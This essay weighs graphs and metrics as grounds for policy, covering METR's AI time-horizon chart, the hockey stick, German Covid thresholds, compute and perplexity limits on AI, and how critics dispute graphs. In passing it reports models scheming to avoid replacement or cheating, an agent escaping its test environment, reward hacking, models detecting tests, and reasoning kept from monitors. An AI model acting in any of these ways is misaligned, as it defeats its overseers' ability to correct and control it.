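Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit Transluce, wants measurements like METR's to guide policy. In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026), he compares them with the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air that Charles Keeling began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. He calls global monitoring of temperature and carbon dioxide the foundation of modern climate policy. But he concedes that carbon dioxide was natural to track because scientists understood how emissions cause warming, and that the choice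 is less obvious for AI. The Keeling curve also directly measures a physical quantity, whereas METR's chart, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, plots statistical estimates.

### Whether graphs persuade

People who worry about misleading graphs often assume that a graph makes any claim more convincing. The best-known evidence for this is *Blinded with Science*, a 2014 paper by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University. Participants read a short text about a new drug, and some also saw a simple bar chart that repeated a figure from the text. About 97% of those who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of the others. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference was about eight people.

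Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen repeated the experiment four times with a total of 623 people and published the results in 2018. Adding the chart to the text made it no more persuasive, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand the figures slightly. Since the drug in the text did work, the chart may have persuaded people in the first experiment by helping them understand the evidence. Cornell found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his other papers.

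The failed replication fits the Canadian experiment on pandemic charts, in which people who saw no chart supported confinement about as much as those who did. None of these experiments used a famous graph that people had seen for years with a political message attached, so they can't rule out that such a graph persuades people. But they make it unlikely that a graph persuades just by looking scientific. The hockey stick and METR's chart may have mattered more by giving people who already wanted to act, such as Gore and Sanders, something short to cite.

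### The dependence test

To see how much a policy argument depends on a graph, it helps to write the argument as a chain of five premises: the measurement is sound, the trend is real, the trend will continue, it will cause harm, and the proposed policy would reduce that harm. The next step is to ask what evidence for each premise would remain without the graph. The number of people who cite the graph is a poor guide to this.

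Suppose someone gives the premises probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, each assuming the ones before it. Multiplying them gives about 17%. If losing the graph lowers the second premise from 0.9 to 0.8, the result falls only to 15%. If the graph was the main evidence for the third premise, and losing it lowers that premise from 0.7 to 0.35, the result halves. A policy can still be worth adopting at 15% if the harm it is meant to prevent would be very large, so the test measures how much the argument depends on the graph, not whether the argument succeeds.

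| Premise | Climate, without the hockey stick | AI, without METR's chart |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement is sound | Thermometer records since 1850 | Other AI tests, company revenue, chip rents |
| The trend is real | Warming on land and at sea | Faster progress on most indices |
| It will continue | Known physics and continuing emissions | Rising investment, with no comparable theory |
| Harm follows | Higher seas, hotter summers, damaged crops | Deception in tests, misuse, lost jobs |
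| The policy helps | Lower emissions mean less warming | Disputed |

Climate scientists can make the case for human-caused warming without the thousand-year curve. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and the Keeling curve shows it accumulating. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. The IPCC's 2001 summary used the reconstruction as one of several reasons to think recent warming was not entirely natural. The National Research Council's panel concluded in 2006 that such reconstructions were not the primary evidence for human-caused warming.

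A warmer Middle Ages wouldn't necessarily weaken the case either. If small changes in sunlight and volcanic activity had made the eleventh century as warm as the 1990s, the climate would be more sensitive to small pushes, including those from carbon dioxide. If the oceans had produced the medieval warmth on their own, the case would be weaker, because they might also explain more of the recent warming. Even so, the IPCC put the curve in the first figure of its summary, which invited people to think that everything else depended on it.

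The case for regulating AI is harder to assess because it has no equivalent of climate physics, though other evidence supports its first two premises. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in three of its four records. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at an annualised rate of 700% over six months. The cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December, even though the world's AI computing power was tripling every year.

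Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that the AI tests confirm each other. Which tests people use depends on what models can do, so a shared flaw in measurement could produce the same apparent acceleration on Epoch's index and METR's chart. Revenue and chip rents avoid that problem, but they measure how much customers will pay, which can rise quickly when a product becomes a little more reliable.

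METR's chart has no bearing on the last two premises, that a more capable AI would deceive its makers and that a ban on data centres would slow AI down. Bengio bases his fears mainly on experiments in which models schemed to avoid replacement or cheated. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year. In his talk, he used the METR trend to address one ability he thought AI still lacked, planning over long periods.

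The calls for regulation also predate the chart. In March 2023, two years before METR published the chart, Bengio signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and the European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Without METR's chart, advocates would still have arguments for testing models before release, reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers, because those arguments rest on what AI can already do or on how little outsiders know.

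Without the chart, these arguments would lose most of their precision about time. Revenue figures and test scores can suggest that progress is fast, but they can't be converted into a date when AI could do a month of programming unaided. An argument that Congress must act before 2028 needs such a date, and so does a plan to halt training at a given level of ability. The date is uncertain even with the chart. Wiblin admitted that he had overstated the chart as evidence that AI would soon take over AI research, because programming is only part of that work. Sanders could have introduced the same bill without his sentence about METR, but Kokotajlo and colleagues would have needed another basis for many of their dates.

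## Deciding whether a limit can be set on a measured quantity

Sanders's bill would work the same way whatever METR's chart showed, because it sets no limit in hours of work. Other laws impose a consequence when the quantity on a graph's vertical axis passes a stated value. An error of a factor of two hardly matters in a speech, but under such a law it can decide whether a shop may open or a company may train a model.

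Before setting a limit on a measured quantity, officials need to know whether it can be measured before the act they want to control, and how closely it tracks the harm. They also need to decide who will measure it and who can change the limit later, and to work out how people could shift the number without reducing the harm. It is hard to find a quantity that can be measured early and also tracks the harm closely, because those available early tend to be several steps removed from the harm.

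### Germany's case-rate triggers

On 6 May 2020 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of Germany's 16 states agreed that any district with more than 50 new cases per 100,000 residents in seven days would have to bring back restrictions. The number came from the capacity of local health offices to trace contacts. The governments had planned a tracing team of five for every 20,000 residents, so at the threshold each team would get ten new cases a week, or two per tracer. Beyond that, officials expected to lose track of who had infected whom.

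That November, parliament wrote the limit of 50 reported cases per 100,000 people, and a lower one of 35, into the Infection Protection Act. By then, 50 reported cases no longer represented the same number of infections as in May, because German laboratories had gone from about 400,000 tests a week to about 1.6 million in early November. If testing finds one infection in five, 50 reported cases mean 250 infections, but if it finds two in five, they mean 125. A district that tested more therefore reached the limit with fewer infections, which gave a council that wanted to keep its shops open a reason to test less. By Christmas the national rate was close to 200, so the limit no longer separated the worst districts from the rest.

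A German federal law of April 2021 kept the weekly case rate per 100,000 residents as its measure but changed the thresholds. It imposed night curfews in districts where the rate stayed above 100 for three days and closed classrooms where it exceeded 165. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law that November and accepted the case rate as a usable early signal.

Vaccination changed the meaning of the case number more than testing had. If one case in 50 is fatal before vaccination and one in 200 afterwards, 200 cases mean four deaths before and one after. In September 2021, with about 60% of the population fully vaccinated, parliament made hospital admissions per 100,000 people the main measure, and in November the federal and state governments set thresholds of 3, 6 and 9. Admissions measure harm more directly than cases do, but they come later. The national health agency also assigned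 each admission to the week in which the infection had been registered, so a week's figure kept rising as reports came in and could end up nearly twice as high as first published.

Officials could tell when to revise the original threshold, unlike many later ones, because it was based on tracing capacity. If the health offices hired twice as many tracers, officials could raise the threshold to 100.

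### Computing power in AI law

Legislators have mostly chosen computing power as the quantity to regulate in AI, because developers can calculate it before they start training. The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each managing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in 290.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts those used in later fine-tuning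 and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report before they release a model above the threshold, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework. Only the legislature can change the threshold, though a state department has to recommend updates every year from 2027.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that because Kaplan said "most", the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more. If one of them did, Anthropic is still subject to SB 53 as a company, but it could release its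 other models without the report that the law requires for frontier models.

Better training methods explain most of this. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did not slow its research.

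Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October that a draft bill with that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kaplan and Sacks can both be right, because cheaper chips let more small companies cross any fixed threshold, while better methods let stronger models stay below it.

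A badly placed limit does little damage when crossing it only brings paperwork, but it matters more in a treaty meant to slow AI down. One concern is that such treaties depend on monitoring the largest computing clusters, and that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to be dangerous.

Limiting a company's total research computing may work better than limiting each training run, since Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that such a limit has to slow progress substantially, hold up when companies relabel their work, and be simple enough for experts to agree on what counts. A limit that counted everything a company does would pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield would rather exempt safety work, so that companies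 can put their spare chips to good use, but companies can try to stretch any exemption to cover other work.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting how good models become. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, backed the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI can exceed people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each limit. They argue that the rules must be shared, or cautious companies will fall behind. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

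Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Canadian education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the post calling for limits as a fancy way of saying that there are none. This is too harsh, because Pachocki asked developers to stay below a line until researchers reach a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

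Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.01, so the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.15, and call it log-perplexity or loss. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured loss on a sample of its own code, and it fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% for GPT-4o to 48% for the unreleased model.

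OpenAI had good reasons for choosing perplexity. It sums up broad ability, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that Kaplan and others consider riskier. It can also keep improving after test scores approach their maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score on the MMLU exam rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90%, which is close to the practical maximum because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

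Pachocki expects surprising new abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he can't say which. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older rate, they would take about 18 and 28 months. So a limit in that range could take effect within a few months if the acceleration is real. OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small.

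Companies' loss figures also can't be compared yet, because each company uses its own data and units. A loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 doesn't show that it is better than GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. A passage with a total loss of 1,000 averages 1.0 per token if it is split into 1,000 tokens, but 0.67 if it is split into 1,500. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove that difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could easily build a shared set of test data.

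Kaplan's first objection is harder to fix. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage adds. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan regards loss as setting a minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum.

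Pachocki had pointed out this gap himself and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the table counts against a limit on loss alone. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would achieve. Among models that anyone can download, those with equal perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. On that evidence a cap could slow progress by at most half, though Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading companies. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the cap as a start, provided a third party judges compliance.

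They also propose limiting research on pretraining methods. Otherwise, they warn, companies would keep discovering better training methods that they couldn't use while the limit was in force, and could apply them all at once if it were lifted or lose them to a rival through a leak.

Kaplan also argued that capping pretraining would push companies towards small models trained with very heavy reinforcement learning. He thinks this is more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. He cited Anthropic's automated audits of four models, in which the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak because it covers only one company's models, and the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI fears the opposite, that stronger pretrained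 models are riskier because they can do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the monitors to improve too. Neither company has shown which route is safer.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people are rewarded or restricted on the basis of it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in banking tended to break down when the authorities used them for control.

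Kaplan's remaining objection is that loss would be easy to manipulate. A developer can make it look worse, without necessarily harming the finished product, by changing how training winds down, training partly on a different objective, or neglecting the format of the test data. In the four-token example, lowering the last probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raises perplexity from 3.2 to 5.6. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Inspectors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

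Some measures are easier to game than others. Customers never see a model's loss, so a company can make it worse with almost no harm to its business. To lower a capability score, the company has to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

A measure can lose its meaning for reasons other than Goodhart's law. German case rates became much less informative because of vaccines, and computing power is becoming less informative because better methods save money. Both changes would have happened without any rule, and officials can deal with such drift by reviewing the number on a schedule. Gaming starts only once there is a rule, so the years in which a model's training loss tracked its ability are weak evidence of whether it would still do so under a cap.

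### A limit in hours of work

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, would avoid Kaplan's first objection because METR tests finished models. It also comes closer to measuring what people fear, an AI that carries out long projects alone. But this testing happens after the model is built, when its makers may already be using it. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the release, and testing on tasks that take people a week could take longer.

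The limit would also have to fall within the range METR can measure. The best models have already passed 16 hours, the point above which METR called its old tasks unreliable. Even in the middle of the range, the estimates are too imprecise for a strict limit. If the limit were 13 hours, Opus 4.6 would have been over it in February and under it in March, after METR's correction. Legislators would have to decide whose tasks count, since Naam found a far shorter time horizon on OpenAI's own work than on benchmarks.

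This weakness affects any rule that depends on testing a model's abilities. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and many such commitments take effect only when a model reaches a stated ability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned that the evaluations were not on track to determine when that happens.

A time horizon is better suited to triggering a closer look than to stopping a project. Kaplan proposes something similar, with loss as an early warning, a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks that monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as performance. Both companies have agreed to host outside evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario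 Amodei, wants developers to wait a set number of days before using a new model for AI research. The evaluators could test the model in that time, which deals with the delay. Somebody would still have to decide which results should prevent a model from being used.

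## Sorting criticisms and seeing how they spread

People who have found a mistake in a graph and people who dislike the policy it supports often make the same complaints about it. Anyone answering them needs to know which complaints could change the conclusion. Criticisms of the four graphs fall into five kinds: a fault that changes the conclusion, a fault that doesn't, a misreading by users, an objection to the policy presented as a technical one, and an attack on the authors. The first two kinds can be told apart by correcting the fault and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

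IHME's early forecast of American Covid deaths assumed that deaths would fall as fast as they had risen. This fault changed the conclusion, because the expected toll nearly doubled when IHME added a model of transmission. The centring error in the hockey stick made much less difference, since the graph kept its shape when Wahl and Ammann corrected it.

The claim that Moore predicted a doubling every 18 months is a misreading. Quoting him correctly fixes the error without any change to his graph.

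The engineer who called Imperial's results worthless had found a real defect in the program, but published the criticism on Lockdown Sceptics, a blog that existed to oppose lockdowns. Readers can ask whether such a critic would accept the policy if the defect disappeared. Eglen's reruns of the program came within about 5% of the published figures, and the blog went on opposing lockdowns. The magazine *Reason*, by contrast, openly attacked SEMATECH as a subsidy, which made its argument easier to judge.

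The clearest example of an attack on the authors concerns METR. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, complained that METR's chief executive had advocated "fringe ideological positions like open borders". Views on immigration have no bearing on how long a programming task takes.

Critics can also dispute the correction. With the centring corrected, the hockey stick survives only if the analyst keeps at least four principal components. In testimony collected on Climate Audit, Edward Wegman, a statistician who reviewed the dispute for a congressional committee, objected that analysts must choose their method before they see the data. He summarised his objection as "Method Wrong + Answer Correct = Bad Science". The rule is sound, but it applies to the analysts' procedure and can't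 establish how warm the fifteenth century was. Wahl and Ammann's version without principal components avoids the choice of how many to keep and also passed validation, though it scored far worse without the bristlecone pines.

The same fault can also matter for one conclusion and not for another. METR's formula treats tasks of the same length as equally hard for an AI. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, such tasks vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones pull the 80% time horizon down more than the easy ones push it up. This makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long, but correcting them moves forecasts by about a year at most, because a tenfold change is 3.3 doublings, which take about a year at the recent pace. The fault should therefore matter much more to a manager deciding which jobs to give a model than to a legislator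 asking whether AI will manage month-long tasks by 2035.

### The hockey stick from 2003 to 2009

McIntyre and McKitrick met in an internet chat group for climate sceptics. In October 2003 they published their first critique in *Energy & Environment*, a British social-science journal "known for contrarian views", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Reason Foundation's *Breaking the ‘Hockey Stick’*. They sent a critique to *Nature* in January 2004, and when the journal rejected it, they put it online with the correspondence. This account comes from DeSmog UK's *Was the Climate Deniers' Hunt for Flaws in Michael Mann's Hockey Stick* (2015), which is hostile to them.

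Early in 2005 McIntyre started the blog Climate Audit, partly to answer RealClimate, where Mann and other climate scientists were posting rebuttals. A journal could take months to print a reply, but on a blog he could answer the same day, and readers could follow each step of the argument and join in.

That February, *Geophysical Research Letters*, a respected journal, published the paper on the centring error, and on 14 February the critique was on the front page of the Wall Street Journal. Regalado's article, *In Climate Debate, The 'Hockey Stick' Leads to a Face-Off* (2005), called the graph "one of the pillars of the case for man-made global warming". The newspaper's website went further, telling readers that hundreds of people had used the graph to argue that the industrial era caused global warming, as McIntyre noted in *Wall Street Journal* (2005) on Climate Audit. A reconstruction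 of past temperatures can't establish a cause, so this credited the graph with more than Mann and colleagues had claimed for it.

ES&T, the magazine of the journal *Environmental Science & Technology*, counted 2,209 words in the Wall Street Journal's front-page article and 169 in a story the newspaper ran that April. Four days after the front-page article, the newspaper's editorial page praised it and attacked the hockey stick, the IPCC and the science of global warming. Mann complained that readers would wrongly think McIntyre had invalidated his work.

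On 23 June 2005 Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote to Mann, Bradley and Hughes. His letters mentioned "methodological flaws and data errors" in their studies, but he demanded to know all the financial support they had ever received, the funding source for every study they had conducted, and the location of the data for every study they had published. He also wrote to the IPCC chairman and to the director of the National Science Foundation, who, according to AIP, had to list all grants for climate research.

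Henry Waxman, a Democrat on the same committee, protested in a letter that the demands were burdensome and intrusive (Waxman 2005). Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, told Barton that the purpose seemed to be to intimidate scientists. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed limits on emissions, welcomed the letters, saying, "We've always wanted to get the science on trial."

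A science-policy blog post from that week, *The Barton Letters* (2005), called the inquiry both reasonable and unreasonable, which is fair. Asking for Mann's computer code was reasonable, because he had declined to release all of it and Congress had paid for much of the research. But asking about the funding of three scientists' whole careers turned a question about one step in a calculation into an investigation of the people who did it. Barton also acted before anyone had published an independent estimate of how much the error mattered. The comments by Huybers and by von Storch and Zorita came out that October, and Wahl and Ammann's paper in 2007. In the meantime, Senator Jim Inhofe, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, had also taken up McIntyre's paper.

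### "Hide the decline"

In November 2009 someone took about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and made them public. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) reports that people referred to them extensively at the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen shortly afterwards.

In the best-known email, sent ten years earlier on 16 November 1999, Phil Jones of the unit wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" of adding the real temperatures to each series for the last 20 years, and from 1961 for Keith's "to hide the decline". Mike was Michael Mann, whose 1998 paper in *Nature* had shown thermometer readings on the same graph as the reconstruction. Keith was Keith Briffa, whose reconstruction from northern trees had stopped following temperature around 1960. Jones was preparing the cover graph for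 an annual statement by the World Meteorological Organization. He cut Briffa's curve at 1960, where it began to fall, and continued the line with thermometer readings.

The decline was therefore in the temperatures inferred from trees. Measured temperatures were rising, and when Jones wrote, 1998 was the warmest year on record. Many readers thought measured temperatures were falling. That December Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president in 2008, wrote in the Washington Post that scientists had manipulated data to hide a decline in global temperatures. The word "trick" was also open to misreading, because it can mean either a deception or a neat way of solving a problem. Jones told the inquiry that he had meant the second.

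A defender who corrected only Palin's misreading would have left a valid criticism unanswered. Jones cut one series short and joined thermometer readings to the reconstructions, and he disclosed neither step in the graph or its caption. Russell and colleagues found the graph misleading for that reason. Restoring the missing decades wouldn't change the thermometer record, but it would give readers a reason to trust the medieval part of Briffa's line less.

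### One exhibit for the whole case

According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the hockey stick's critics apparently hoped that undermining Mann's work would bring down the whole science of global warming. This strategy works best on people who believe the whole case rests on one graph, as readers of the Journal's front page might have. If the audience forgets the evidence from thermometers, the oceans and the physics of carbon dioxide, the critics don't need to answer it.

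Jeffrey Harvey, an ecologist in the Netherlands, and colleagues looked for the same strategy in online writing about polar bears. In a 2018 study, they recorded the claims about Arctic sea ice and the bears in 90 blogs and 92 peer-reviewed papers. They then used principal component analysis, the technique in the hockey stick dispute, to see which sources contained similar claims. About half the blogs grouped with the papers, which mostly reported that the ice was shrinking and that this threatened the bears. The other blogs formed a separate cluster that denied or played down both. About 80% of the blogs in that cluster relied mainly on one source, zoologist Susan Crockford's blog Polar Bear Science.

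Harvey and colleagues described subjects like polar bears as "keystone dominoes". A blogger who convinces readers that the bears are thriving can, without discussing the rest of climate science, suggest that it is equally wrong.

The 80% figure is the most informative result, because it shows that dozens of apparently separate blogs were repeating one source. The two clusters are less surprising, since the researchers grouped the blogs by their opinions on a sharply divisive subject. The study documents the strategy but didn't measure whether reading about bears changed readers' minds about climate change. Mann was one of Harvey's co-authors, and readers could easily conclude from the paper that his own critics had only been attacking the hockey stick to discredit climate science as a whole.

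McIntyre and McKitrick found a mistake that the referees of a leading journal had missed, and specialists with no wish to help them confirmed it. They were also right that the graph's early centuries depended heavily on a few trees. People check calculations by looking for flaws, so it was reasonable for them to hunt for flaws, as DeSmog UK describes them doing, even though other scientists had already replicated the main findings.

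McKitrick also had a better argument than the falling dominoes. In the abstract of an April 2005 talk, posted in Climate Audit's *McKitrick*, he wrote that the political question was whether the IPCC had betrayed people's trust by letting a deeply flawed study dominate. That argument can hold even if the planet is still warming, because if an organisation fails to check its most prominent graph, people have some reason to wonder whether it checked the others.

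How much a fault in one figure should make readers doubt the rest of an assessment depends on how critics found it. Suppose each figure has a 1% chance of being wrong in a careful assessment and a 5% chance in a careless one, and each assessment contains 100 figures. If critics check one figure at random, they are five times as likely to find a fault in the careless assessment. If they check all 100, they will find at least one fault 63% of the time in the careful assessment and 99% of the time in the careless one, so they are only about 1.6 times as likely to find one in the careless assessment. The hockey stick falls somewhere between these cases. Critics chose it because it was famous, but readers could also expect the IPCC to have checked a famous figure with special care.

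Both sides in the dispute also attacked authors. McIntyre pointed out on Climate Audit that Wahl had first studied divinity and Ammann geology. Wegman noted that Mann listed himself as a co-adviser of Ammann's doctorate. DeSmog UK brought up McIntyre's career in mining and oil exploration, and reported that McKitrick had mixed up degrees and radians in a different climate study. Ammann's connection to Mann is a good reason to want a second check of the calculation, but none of these facts changes the result of that check.

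### Careful charts from the pandemic's sceptics

Defenders of a graph often suppose that their critics can't read it. Crystal Lee and colleagues at MIT tested a version of this idea in a 2021 study. They analysed about half a million tweets about pandemic charts, with some 41,000 images, to see which charts circulated among which groups. They also followed discussions for six months in Facebook groups that opposed masks and other restrictions.

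Lee and colleagues found that the sceptics used much the same kinds of chart as health departments and newspapers, often just as polished, and drew them from official data. Members of the Facebook groups showed one another how to download and plot the figures. They argued about how officials defined a case or a death, and they distrusted charts whose makers didn't share the underlying data. Lee and colleagues concluded that the groups were skilled with data and respected it, but differed from public health officials over whom they trusted to interpret the numbers and what they thought the numbers justified.

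More lessons in reading charts would not have settled the dispute. Suppose two people agree that a county will have ten Covid deaths a week with its schools open and six with them closed. One thinks saving four lives a week justifies closing the schools, and the other doesn't. They read the chart the same way, so a better chart wouldn't resolve their disagreement. That disagreement would be easier to see if they argued about whether to close schools, but official talk of following the data encouraged both sides to argue about curves.

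Scrutiny of this kind sometimes found real faults, such as the one Heneghan noticed in how Public Health England was counting deaths. But some sceptics' conclusions were wrong. Many of their charts from 2020 were meant to show that the crisis was over, but American deaths peaked the following January. Lee and colleagues chose to study active, organised groups, so their findings describe the most diligent sceptics and can't show how common such care was.

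### Critics of METR from both directions

In March 2025, METR's first prominent critics, Marcus and Davis, objected mainly that its publicity had left out the paper's qualifications. Marcus returned to the chart in May 2026, after METR's estimate for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, reached about 16 hours and caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he assumed for the sake of argument that METR had made the graph carefully, and criticized the people who were panicking. He wrote that a model that passes nearly all the tasks at 50% success still has much room to improve at 80% or 95%, and that the tasks cover only software. He also predicted that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of jobs that people do online.

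He called extending such curves the trillion-pound baby fallacy. An eight-pound baby that kept doubling its weight every four months would weigh a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. The example shows that doubling must stop, but not when, and Moore's line lasted for decades. One reader added that "linear progress on a log scale looks exponential", and that the chart would show only steady gains on an ordinary axis. The reader had this backwards, because METR's straight line is on a log scale and would curve steeply upwards on an ordinary axis.

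Witkin's critique began as a post on his own blog, Arachne. By 21 January 2026 an edited version had appeared in Transformer, which regularly cites METR's chart. Witkin concluded in *Against the METR graph* that the graph "cannot be saved" and that people should look for better information elsewhere. A reader replied that the useful question was how far the graph should change anyone's mind, and suggested that Witkin write down his predictions of what a better-paid or better-chosen group of people would achieve and take them to METR.

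In June 2026 the essay circulated again, first on Reddit and then on news sites. By then METR had enlarged its collection of tasks, and the estimates causing excitement were for models released after Witkin wrote. His doubts about paying people by the hour still applied, but his figures described the first version of the chart. When a criticism is shared without its date, readers can think it describes the latest version.

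Critics next singled out some evaluators for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. METR had helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. METR answered that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano had joined the board only after the investigation ended. Foundation for Freedom Online published its article three days later.

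METR's two reports of November 2026 drew a larger response. The first, on 5 November, assessed Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) presented it to a general audience as a finding that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz criticised METR for not anticipating the speedup sooner. He pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic's own documentation had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and he thought anyone surprised by the report had been estimating badly.

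The second report, by Kinniment and colleagues, came out on 20 November. A day later, Naam argued that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work. But he called the people at METR competent and honest, and said they understood the gap and were working to close it. He was harshest about Anthropic, which he called irresponsible for making METR redact its most compelling evidence. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is much closer than Naam does, also wanted more disclosure and backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

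The main difference from the hockey stick is that no single policy unites METR's critics, whereas Barton, Inhofe and Ebell all opposed limits on emissions. Some of METR's critics think the chart exaggerates progress, others think it underestimates it, and many share METR's worries. Marcus has called for regulation of AI for years. ErnestScribbler set out to test METR's trend and ended up largely supporting it. Criticism from people who want the same laws is harder to dismiss as political, and METR has good reason to answer it in detail.

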